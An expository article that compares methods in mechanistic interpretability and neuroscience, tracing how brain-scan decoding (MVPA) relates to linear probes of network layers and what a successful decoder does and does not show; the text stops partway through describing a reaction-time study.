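# Mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience: shared methods and shared research strategy

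## What can be observed and changed in a brain and in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of a trained artificial neural network by identifying its internal parts, what they do and how they interact. It is needed because nobody writes source code for a neural network, whereas ordinary software starts as source code that a compiler turns into a file the machine can run. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs suit the task, and engineers get only those numbers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the goal in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* as turning the numbers back into something like source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also describes the work as reverse engineering, if possible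 down to a step-by-step program.

Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for much longer, and leading researchers in mechanistic interpretability have sometimes called their field a "neuroscience of artificial neural networks", as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) report in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), David Barrett, Ari Morcos and Jakob Macke describe the common problem as how large numbers of connected elements transform a stimulus, stage by stage, until the system can do something as complex as recognising an object. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that the two fields share goals, concepts and methods, and differ in principle only in the material they study. That material is opaque tissue in one case and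 a more accessible artificial system in the other, which has large practical consequences.

### What a scanner and an electrode record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows activity across a whole human brain without surgery, but it measures neural activity indirectly. Active tissue receives extra oxygenated blood, which slightly alters the local magnetic field, and the scanner detects this change. At each time point, the scanner records one value for each voxel, the smallest volume element of the image. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, an explainer from 2004, reports that voxels on the best machines then measured 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres, about the size of a grain of rice, and that a brain contains some 150,000 of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives 27 cubic millimetres as typical, equivalent to a cube three millimetres wide. A voxel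 of that size averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The signal is also slow. It peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, and a refractory period of roughly ten seconds follows. A single response is hard to tell from noise, so experimenters repeat and average, and an hour in the scanner yields few usable trials. For animal studies, *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Conscious Animals* reports that detecting a statistically reliable change takes one to two minutes of repeated acquisitions.

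fMRI pools the activity of many neurons, which hides much of the detail. The signal mainly reflects the input that reaches a group of neurons and much less their output, as *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains. It also does not distinguish neurons that excite their neighbours from neurons that inhibit them. A preference for one kind of stimulus shows up only if many neurons in the same spot share it. For that reason, *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a study of songbirds, warns against inferring the selectivity of individual neurons from fMRI.

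Electrodes can record those individual neurons. A fine wire in the tissue picks up a cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal other cells, while the animal looks at pictures or performs a task. The experimenter learns only how the cell responds to the stimuli tested, which is arguably the central difficulty of the method, according to *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex*. Cortical neurons are also noisy, so the same picture shown twice may produce different numbers of spikes. To estimate a cell's underlying firing rate from a single trial, researchers generally need a statistical model that removes the noise.

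Coverage has improved, though unevenly. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues reported that nearly complete recordings at the level of single neurons existed for only two animals, the roundworm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish. Researchers could record the whole fruit fly brain at lower resolution, and one group had imaged up to a million neurons at once in mice. Wiring maps, called connectomes, existed for the worm and, more recently, the fly.

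Neuroscientists can also change brain activity by damaging or cooling a region, passing a small current through an electrode, or using optogenetics, in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off. They can rarely impose a chosen pattern of activity on a chosen set of cells. Tools for this exist, but Mineault and colleagues describe their adoption as limited.

### What a network gives to the researcher

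An artificial neural network consists of units in layers. A unit takes the values that arrive from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

$a_i = f\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\right)$

Here $x_j$ are the incoming values, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_i$ a constant, and $f$ a function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result $a_i$ is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights and constants. Language models also use operations that move information from one word to another, but these are arithmetic too, and a computer can save every intermediate result.

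*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists advantages of studying a network rather than a brain. A researcher can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same unchanged units if the recording lacks something. The researcher can also read the weights, whereas Olah noted that even a complete connectome doesn't show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers everywhere can study the same network. For example, any of them can examine unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, which detects cars. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell soon loses access to it because the probe has to come out, the animal dies or the cell itself drifts.

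Weight sharing, one item on the list, depends on the type of network. In networks for images, many units share the same weights and differ only in the part of the picture they cover. Olah estimated that the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough for a team to study each one, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

Interventions are just as easy. A researcher can set a unit to zero or any other value, copy an activation from one run to another, change a single weight, or remove a whole layer. The original network remains saved on disk, so a thousand different "lesions" can each start from the same intact network.

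Olah gave a keynote at the neuroscience conference Cosyne in 2026. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attending neuroscientist's account, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains and that failing to understand them would be a bad sign for understanding the brain. The neuroscientist accepted this but thought the argument was poorly suited to the audience, since many people at the conference want to know about animals and have no special interest in intelligent systems as such.

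Complete access to a network's numbers does not by itself explain what the network does. Keller and Eisenmann observe that researchers understand a language model's hardware, equations and training objective well, but still cannot predict many of its capabilities from them. Even with full access, measurements can depend on the experimenter's choices. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that the result of swapping activations between runs varies with how the experimenter corrupts the input and which score is used to judge the effect.

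In a few respects the brain is easier to study than an artificial network. Neurons with similar preferences often sit close together, whereas the order of units in an ordinary network layer is arbitrary. This clustering may make a brain region easier to interpret, and it is part of the reason why even a measurement as coarse as a voxel carries information. Neuroscientists can also compare species and follow a structure through evolution and development, and Mineault and colleagues see no ready counterpart for this in artificial networks.

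### Patterns as points, and how to read them

Most of the methods that the two fields share start from the activation pattern, the list of values that a set of voxels, neurons or units takes in response to one input. A list of two values is a point in a plane, a list of three a point in a room, and a list of 4,000 a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture but in which distances and boundaries work in the same way. Palenciano, Senoussi and colleagues (2023), in *Canonical template tracking*, illustrate this with two voxels and a boundary between animate and inanimate things. Invented numbers show how such a case works:

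| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 1 minus voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cup | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Wardrobe | 3 | 4 | −1 |

No cut-off on either voxel alone separates the animals from the objects. Averaging the two voxels doesn't help, because the average is 2.5 for both the animals and the objects. But the difference between the voxels sorts all four pictures correctly. This is the idea behind multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), a family of methods for reading information from the joint pattern of many voxels or neurons instead of from each alone.

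A decoder is a model that predicts a property of the stimulus or task from activation patterns. In the example, the decoder is the rule "subtract voxel 2 from voxel 1 and answer *animate* if the result is positive". A computer fits such a rule to labelled examples, and the researcher tests it on patterns not used in the fitting. If it does better than chance on these patterns, they carry information about the property.

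An encoder runs in the opposite direction and predicts activation from properties of the stimulus. For voxel 1 in the table, the formula

activation = 1 + 1 × (animate) + 2 × (large)

gives the right value for all four pictures, if each bracket counts as 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The encoder brings out something that the decoder leaves in the dark: voxel 1 responds more to size than to life. Both models fit the same data, and they answer different questions about it.

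The same table could come from a network, with units in place of voxels, because the arithmetic does not depend on blood flow. Researchers usually call a decoder trained on a network's activations a probe.

The rule "voxel 1 minus voxel 2" also defines a direction in the plane, with animals towards one end and objects towards the other. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents, and they usually take a feature to correspond to a direction of this kind. Sometimes the direction coincides with a single unit, as with the car detector, but often it spans many units. Researchers use the term constantly but have not settled its definition. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of representation, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, while Olah told an audience that he had no really compelling definition.

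Features connected by weights form circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable function. The car detector in InceptionV1, for example, receives input from a window detector and a wheel detector. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part, so someone who knows what the units detect can read the weights as a description of a car. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) turned this approach into a research programme of studying the connections between features to find the algorithms in the weights.

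### Equivalence, priority and descent

It is easy to draw up lists of matching methods. Mineault and colleagues place the measurement of a neuron's preferences beside the same measurement on a unit, optogenetics beside the removal of network components, and MVPA beside probes. A list like that records resemblance. For each pair on it one still has to ask whether the procedure is the same, whether one field took it from the other, and whether a result licenses the same conclusion in both. (The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook think that the likeness that matters lies elsewhere, in research strategy.)

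People often confuse the first two of these questions. Two methods are equivalent if they perform the same calculation on the same form of data and produce the same kind of result. A method has priority if it came first. Descent means that the later users got the method from the earlier ones, directly or through intermediaries, and the evidence has to come from citations, testimony or the careers of people who changed fields. An older, identical method need not be the source of a newer one, because two groups can develop the same method independently or borrow it from a third.

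Keller and Eisenmann describe probing as both "heavily inspired by neuroscientific methods" and "essentially equivalent" to MVPA. Anyone can check the equivalence by comparing the two procedures, but that comparison can't show whether neuroscience inspired probing, which is a historical claim.

The history of probing is probably complicated. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers adopted it later, and specialists in natural language processing complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" methods already in use. If the newcomers adopted probing, their immediate source was natural language processing, and neuroscience was at most a more distant one; if they rediscovered it independently, they inherited it from neither field. Palenciano and colleagues describe the classifiers that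 neuroscientists use to decode brain scans as machine-learning classifiers, so part of the borrowing ran from computer science to neuroscience.

Equivalent methods may not support the same conclusions in a brain and in a network. Hu and colleagues find the same gaps in the reasoning of both fields. Information that a decoder can read may play no part in the system's behaviour, and an intervention that changes behaviour may not show what the affected component does. But how far a researcher can close these gaps depends on their access to the system. When a decoder fails on fMRI data, the reason may be noise, too few trials, or neurons with opposite preferences that cancel out inside a voxel. In a network the researcher can exclude all of these, so the failure is much stronger evidence about what that layer makes available to a decoder of that type.

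Neuroscientists can have an advantage in showing that a finding generalises. Repeating an experiment exactly on one network establishes a fact about that network, but a second network trained from a different random start may do the same task differently. Every animal in a neuroscience experiment has its own brain, so a finding that holds across animals has already been tested on different brains, whereas interpretability researchers have to set up the equivalent test deliberately.

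## From classifying brain scans to probing network layers

By the end of the 1990s, neuroscientists had found patches of cortex on the underside of the human temporal lobe that responded more strongly to one kind of picture than to others. The fusiform face area, for example, responded most to faces, and the parahippocampal place area to places. Some researchers concluded that each patch is specialised for the category it responds to most. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, tested whether each category instead evokes its own pattern across the whole region, with weak responses carrying information as well as strong ones. Finding the spot with the strongest response can't settle this, so they compared whole patterns.

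### Comparing two halves of a scan

Six people lay in a scanner and looked at grey-scale pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, and at scrambled images. They had to notice when the same face or object appeared twice in a row from different angles. The pictures were shown in 24-second blocks of a single category, with 12 seconds of rest between blocks. Each person completed twelve five-minute runs, for a total of 96 blocks, twelve per category.

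In this region, the ventral temporal cortex, Haxby and colleagues kept only the voxels whose responses differed reliably between categories. They divided the runs into even-numbered and odd-numbered halves. For each half, they estimated how strongly each voxel responded to each category and subtracted the voxel's average over all categories, so that a voxel that responded equally to every category had a value of zero. This produced eight patterns for each half, one per category.

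The test was whether a category's pattern in one half resembled its own pattern in the other half more than it resembled the pattern of a different category. The measure of resemblance was the correlation, $r$, which is 1 when two lists of values rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In a comparison of chairs with shoes, an identification counted as correct if

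$r(\text{chairs}_{\text{even}}, \text{chairs}_{\text{odd}}) > r(\text{chairs}_{\text{even}}, \text{shoes}_{\text{odd}})$

Here is how that works with invented numbers for four voxels:

| Pattern | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Correlation with chairs (even runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs, even runs | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Chairs, odd runs | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.82 |
| Shoes, odd runs | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |

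Measurement noise makes the two chair patterns differ, but 0.82 is larger than −0.50, so the identification is correct. The test would be meaningless without the split, because any pattern correlates perfectly with itself.

Each pair of categories allowed four comparisons of this kind, which makes 112 per person. On average, 96% were correct, against 50% by chance. There were no errors for faces, houses and scrambled pictures, and even bottles, the hardest category, reached 90%. In a stricter version, a category's correlation with itself had to be higher than its correlations with all seven others. This succeeded in 83% of cases, against 12.5% by chance.

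These figures alone do not rule out specialised patches. If the face area responds strongly to faces in both halves of the data, the two face patterns will correlate even if the rest of the cortex contributes nothing. Haxby and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each pair of categories after removing every voxel that had responded most strongly to either category in either half. About two thirds of the volume remained, and accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. Because a scanner blurs activity slightly into neighbouring voxels, they also removed the neighbours. That took out 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%.

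They also ran the reverse test, using only the voxels that responded most to faces. The pattern within this small area still identified the category in 83% of pairwise comparisons, and did better than chance for every category except shoes. An area that responds most to faces therefore also responds in distinguishable ways to houses and chairs.

Haxby and colleagues also tested whether the patterns reflected brightness or contrast, which the photographs in a category might share. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people had seen faces, houses and chairs both as photographs and as line drawings. With the most responsive voxels again excluded, the response to drawings of a category matched the response to photographs of the same category in 96% of comparisons, which low-level properties of photographs can't explain. Haxby and colleagues concluded that weak responses are an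 integral part of how this cortex represents objects. The accuracies alone don't establish this, because an experimenter may be able to read information from a pattern without the brain using it.

### Classifiers with fitted weights

The comparison of correlations is already a simple decoder. The patterns from one half serve as templates, and a pattern from the other half goes to the template it matches best. But no step of the procedure adjusts the decoder to the job of telling categories apart, so voxels that carry only noise count by the same rule as informative ones. A trained linear classifier gives each voxel its own weight:

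$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the responses of the voxels, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are their weights, and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score decides the category. Training should give a useless voxel a weight near zero. The earlier rule "voxel 1 minus voxel 2" is a classifier of this form with weights 1 and −1.

This flexibility makes overfitting easy. The 2001 experiment yielded 96 blocks per person and, if each voxel is a 3.5-millimetre cube, around 500 voxels. A classifier with more weights than examples can almost always sort its training examples perfectly, even if the labels have been shuffled. Only its accuracy on scans kept out of the training is evidence that it has found a real pattern.

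*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives two early examples of trained classifiers in neuroscience. David Cox and Robert Savoy (2003) trained classifiers to recognise distributed fMRI patterns in human visual cortex and called this "brain reading". Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong (2005) used classifiers to decode what they described as the visual and subjective contents of the brain. They were among the neuroscientists who argued that the classifier should be linear, because a weighted sum reasonably approximates what the next brain region could extract from its input.

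Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, used an artificial neural network as the classifier to test the 2001 hypothesis and reported 83% correct generalisation. *Partially Distributed Representations of Objects and Faces in Ventral Temporal Cortex* came closer still to probing. A classification algorithm learned to sort brain maps by the category a person was viewing, and an identical algorithm learned to sort an image-based description of the same pictures. Categories that were easy to confuse in the brain data also tended to be easy to confuse in the description. Neuroscientists were thus already applying the same decoder to a brain and to a computational representation, though in that experiment they had not yet applied it to the inner layers of a trained network.

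### A linear probe, step by step

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did this with networks that recognise images. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

To probe a finished network, the researcher leaves its weights alone, runs labelled inputs through it and saves the activations of one layer, $h_k$, for each input. These lists are the training data for a separate linear classifier:

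$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each class and one column for each unit, so $W h_k + b$ gives one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct class. The researcher then measures the probe's errors on new inputs and repeats the procedure at the next layer.

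Suppose two units respond to a picture of a cat with activations 2 and 1, like the two voxels in the earlier example. Let the row of $W$ for "animate" be (1, −1), let the row for "inanimate" be (−1, 1), and let $b$ be zero. The scores are 1 and −1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. For the cup, with activations 1 and 2, the probabilities are reversed. The boundary between the two answers is the same as it was for the voxels.

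Alain and Bengio had a practical reason for keeping the probe linear. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. If the probe at layer 10 does better than the probe at layer 5, the difference therefore comes from the layers, not from luck in training. They also kept the probe's errors from flowing back into the network, which would otherwise change to suit the probe if both were trained at the same time.

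Their main result concerns ResNet-50, a network of 16 blocks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It fell at every step except one, where it rose by one percentage point. The classes therefore became steadily easier to separate with a linear boundary, although the training objective applied directly only to the final layer.

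One detail of the method could inflate this trend. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (a detector that the network applies at every position in the image) over all positions. Later blocks have more channels, from 256 at the beginning to 2,048 at the end, so the later probes had more numbers to work with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

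The result may look paradoxical, because a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$

where $I$ is the information that one variable carries about another. Alain and Bengio illustrated the answer with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would warn anyone in time. A linear probe measures whether information is in a form that a simple reader can use, and this can improve while the total amount shrinks.

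Some of the improvement does not require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, whose weights still had their random starting values, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network. The random layers had made the digits easier to separate, so a rise in a probe's accuracy from one layer to the next does not prove that the network has learned anything there. Training reduced the error further at nearly every layer.

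Probes can also expose faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately impractical network of 128 layers and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task with this shortcut, and its overall error did not indicate a problem. Probes showed that the first 64 layers were unused, with no useful signal passing through them.

Some properties become less separable with depth. Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, trained a network to predict the visual features of a picture from its description, given as an unbroken string of speech sounds. They then used a linear classifier (logistic regression) on each of the three hidden layers to predict whether a sound came just before a word boundary. Accuracy was 88% at the lowest layer, 86% at the middle one and 82% at the top, compared with 71% for always answering "no boundary". The task required the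 meaning of the sentence, and information about the form of words became harder to read in higher layers. In ResNet-50, separability rose steadily for the classes that the network had learned to predict.

### Which steps correspond

Ivanova and colleagues define a probe in a way that covers both fields, and most of the individual steps correspond as well:

| Step | Decoding a brain scan | Probing a network |
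|---|---|---|
| Choose a place | A region, and the voxels in it that respond to the stimuli | A layer, and a subset or an average of its units |
| Present labelled stimuli | Repeated blocks of pictures | Many different images or sentences |
| Obtain the patterns | Statistical estimates from a slow, noisy signal | Exact values |
| Fit the decoder | One weight per voxel | One weight per unit and class |
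| Test it | On runs not used in the fitting | On inputs not used in the fitting |
| Compare places | Region against region | Layer against layer |

The check with line drawings has a counterpart too. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, tested whether a classifier could tell from a sentence's vector (the list of numbers a model produces for it) whether the sentence mentioned a human being. None of the human nouns in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising words. Its accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 99.9% across the three models that produced the vectors. In both experiments, the decoder had to detect the property of interest in stimuli unlike those it was trained on.

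Some steps in each field's work have no equivalent in the other's. Researchers who probe a network can block the flow of errors into it, but fMRI needs no such step because a classifier on a computer can't alter the brain whose scans it analyses. Alain and Bengio compared a network before and after training, but a neuroscientist can't return to the same brain at the start of its learning. Haxby and colleagues tested whether the average accuracy of their six subjects was reliably above chance, whereas the percentages for ResNet-50 describe a single network.

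Researchers can collect so much more data from a network than from a brain that it changes how they work. An hour of scanning produced 96 blocks per person. Alain and Bengio passed about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, or 360,000 an hour, and once they had saved the activations to disk, they could train probes on 6,000 images per second.

Some probes are closer to brain decoding than others because of the labels they predict. Alain and Bengio mostly trained their probes to predict the same classes that the network itself had learned to predict, so the result indicates how close a layer is to the network's final answer. Neuroscientists have no such list of the brain's own output classes, so they choose which property to decode. Early probes of language models also decoded properties that researchers chose. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction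 Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues chose three properties of a sentence: its length, the words in it and their order. Using vectors from one kind of network, trained only to reproduce its input sentences, a classifier could assign a sentence to one of eight length ranges with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. The classifier had a hidden layer, so it was not strictly a linear probe, but it resembles MVPA more than Alain and Bengio's probes do in how it tests what a representation contains.

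### The evidence on descent

The method clearly appeared in neuroscience first, since Cox and Savoy published their classifiers thirteen years before the probing papers of 2016. Whether probing descends from this work is harder to establish. Ivanova and colleagues write that the idea "originated in neuroscience" and that several research groups later introduced it to artificial networks. They name four papers from 2016, by Alain and Bengio, Adi and colleagues, Ettinger and colleagues, and Gelderloos and Chrupała. This account establishes the order of events but not whether the four groups knew of the earlier work.

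Kästner and Crook make the stronger claim in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a footnote to the preprint, they write that probing methods "were derived from" MVPA and cite *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019), which does not fit the claim. Bashivan and colleagues used an artificial network to design images that drive chosen sites in the visual cortex to unusually high activity. They did not decode a property from a pattern of activity, their technique passed from networks to neuroscience, and their paper appeared three years after the first probing papers. Kästner and Crook themselves describe the work as using synthetic visualisations, which belong to a different family of methods. In the same footnote, they also cite Ivanova and colleagues for general methodological similarities, and that would have been the better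 reference for the history of probing.

The four papers of 2016 are better evidence because they record what the researchers chose to acknowledge at the time. Only one is known to mention brain decoding. Ettinger and colleagues write that their method "resembles" the decoding of human brain activation in studies of language understanding, and cite a 2015 fMRI study by Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene. In the same sentence they cite earlier work in natural language processing that had used a classifier's accuracy to assess what vectors contain. They evidently knew about brain decoding when they proposed their method, but they don't say the method came from it, and they give equal standing to the precedent from their own field.

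Adi and colleagues relate their work to studies of hidden units in language networks, which they trace back to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, and cite no brain decoding studies. Gelderloos and Chrupała discuss only three kinds of related work: models of how children learn words, systems that caption images, and networks that read text letter by letter.

Alain and Bengio don't cite any neuroscience either, even in the revised version of 2018. The nearest forerunner they name is a 2011 paper by Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, who fitted linear classifiers to transformed activations from successive layers of a network. Their reasoning also suggests that the idea came from within machine learning. An image-recognition network normally ends in a linear classifier followed by softmax, and the probe has the same formula. Alain and Bengio attached the same kind of classifier to every earlier layer.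 Someone who builds such networks could arrive at this idea without having heard of fMRI. They justified the probe's linearity by the ease of training and the form of the network's own last layer, whereas Kamitani and Tong had appealed to what a downstream brain region could read.

The lack of citations to brain decoding is only weak evidence that it had no influence, because authors don't cite everything that has influenced them, and by 2016 brain decoding was well known enough for people to learn of it through talks and conversation. Still, if probing had come from brain decoding, the papers should show some sign of it, and they contain only one sentence about a resemblance. The timing fits independent invention better. The four papers appeared between August and October 2016, and Alain and Bengio, Adi and colleagues, and Ettinger and colleagues do not cite one another's papers from that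 year. Several groups seem to have reached the same idea at once, when networks had become good enough to make people curious about their inner layers.

Neuroscientists and network researchers both took the classifier from statistics and machine learning, which best explains much of the likeness between MVPA and probing. The record suggests that Alain and Bengio independently developed the idea of using a classifier to take measurements inside a system, but neuroscience may have had some influence on Ettinger and colleagues. These papers don't support Keller and Eisenmann's description of probing as heavily inspired by neuroscience. The clearest documented transfer from neuroscience came later and concerned how to use probes. In 2021, Ivanova and colleagues explicitly set out to apply neuroscientists' experience to the design and interpretation of probes. Machine-learning researchers were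 by then already debating how much a probe's accuracy means.

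## What a successful decoder does not show

A successful decoder shows that a brain region or network layer carries the information the decoder predicts, but it doesn't show that the rest of the system uses that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the decoder's dictum is false. The dictum says that if researchers can decode some information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Under their fairly undemanding notion of representation, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information.

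### Why neuroscientists trusted linear decoders

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for the dictum. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity must contain information about them. If the brain stores information in patterns across many neurons, some procedure must be able to read those patterns. Downstream neurons probably read them with something like a weighted sum, which is also what a linear classifier computes. The classifier can therefore stand in for those neurons, and the brain can extract any information that the classifier can. In 2013, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and a co-author turned this idea into a definition by calling a property explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out.

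Ritchie and colleagues object to treating the classifier as a proxy for the brain. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers, because a powerful one can extract information that no brain region could. Ritchie and colleagues consider linear classifiers greedy too, because training favours any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not anything in the brain computes that sum.

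Their clearest example concerns visual motion. An area called V5, or MT+, specialises in processing motion, and most of its neurons prefer a particular direction. In V1, the primary visual cortex, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet an fMRI study from 2009 reported that a decoder was 86% accurate in V1 and only 65% accurate in V5. A later study found that early visual areas respond slightly differently to different directions of motion in a biased way, while V5 does not, which appears to explain the difference.

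Low accuracy also doesn't show that a brain region lacks the information. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent face identity, but a decoder applied to fMRI data from the same patches could not distinguish one face from another.

These cases refute the idea that the region from which a property is best decoded is the one that represents it best. They count less against the weaker claim that decodability is some evidence of representation. V1 does contain motion-sensitive neurons, so the decoding result was accurate evidence that V1 carries information about motion, and was misleading only about where the brain specialises in it. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when combined with other evidence.

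### What orientation decoding picks up

Neuroscientists know what V1 neurons represent but still disagree about why decoding from V1 works. Kamitani and Tong showed in 2005 that a classifier could tell the orientation of a striped pattern from V1 activity recorded with three-millimetre voxels. Neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* gives the width of these columns in humans as only 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres. A voxel should therefore contain columns for many orientations and respond about equally to each orientation.

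One explanation is that the mixture is never perfectly even. A voxel with slightly more tissue that prefers vertical lines will respond slightly more to a vertical grating, and a classifier can combine many such faint preferences. On this account, the decoder indirectly detects columns that are too fine for the scanner to resolve.

A second explanation does not require columns. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) describes a radial bias, in which voxels tend to respond most to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A grating that tilts to the left is roughly radial in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so it drives the parts of V1 that represent those two quarters more strongly. A decoder could identify the tilt just by comparing responses to those quarters with responses to the other two. A third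 possibility is that the decoder uses activity evoked by the edges of the grating rather than by its stripes.

Experimenters can test the second explanation with logarithmic spirals, which keep a constant angle to the radius. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* explains that spirals at 45° and −45° are perpendicular to each other everywhere but equally far from the radial direction, so a radial bias favours neither. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, concluded that a decoder can work without any such large-scale map. Other researchers have continued to find reliable large-scale preferences, and in 2018 de Lange and Ekman, in *Framing orientation selectivity*, described the debate as ongoing. The findings are compatible, since V1 may contain both kinds of signal and a classifier will use any signal that improves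 its accuracy.

The dictum's conclusion is true here, because V1 does represent orientation. But neuroscientists know that from other evidence, and the decoder may have succeeded for a reason that has little to do with how V1 encodes orientation. In a region they understand less well, the decoder's accuracy would look just as convincing, but they would have no independent knowledge to check it against.

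### Decoding from the retina

Everything a person sees passes through the retina, and by the data processing inequality, later processing cannot add information about the original input. Activity in the retina must therefore contain enough information to tell a face from a house, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises faces. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

Suppose that the activity $Y$ at an early stage fully determines the activity at a later stage, $Z = F(Y)$, and that a decoder $g$ can read faces from $Z$. Then the decoder

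$g(F(Y))$

reads faces from $Y$ exactly as well. It does so by carrying out, inside the decoder, all the processing that the brain performs between the two stages. If there is no limit on the decoder's complexity, the later stage can therefore never have an advantage, and decoding accuracy cannot reveal where recognition takes place. Restricting the decoder to a weighted sum helps, because a weighted sum usually can't imitate $F$. This is a good reason to use linear decoders, even though it doesn't make them safe stand-ins for the brain.

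The argument assumes that information moves in one direction. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this is true of the layers in many artificial networks but only possibly true of perceptual areas in the brain. In a 2008 study, people saw objects at the edge of their visual field, and a classifier could decode their shape from the part of V1 that represents the centre. The researchers took this as evidence of feedback from other areas. Decoding from an early brain area may therefore pick up the results of later processing. A researcher can rule this out from the wiring in a network without feedback.

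### Whether decoded information predicts behaviour

A decoder is more informative about the brain if its output also predicts what people do. In a 2007 study, a classifier could decode the category of a shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, an area further along the visual pathway. Decoding from early visual areas did not depend on whether the person had answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital complex worked only on correct trials.

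Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, searched the brain for this kind of link using reaction times. Each picture's activity pattern lies at some distance from a linear classifier's boundary:

$\text{distance} = \dfrac{|w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b|}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}}$

A pattern close to the boundary is ambiguous for the classifier. If the brain decides from the same information and in a similar way, people should take longer to categorise the picture that produced this pattern than pictures whose patterns are far from the boundary.

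The study used two existing sets of brain scans, each from 15 people. One group had seen 92 objects on a white background and the other 118 objects in natural scenes, while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, such as animate or inanimate, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. At every location in the brain, the researchers trained a classifier on a small cluster of voxels. They tested how accurate it was and whether an object's distance from its decision boundary predicted the reaction times.

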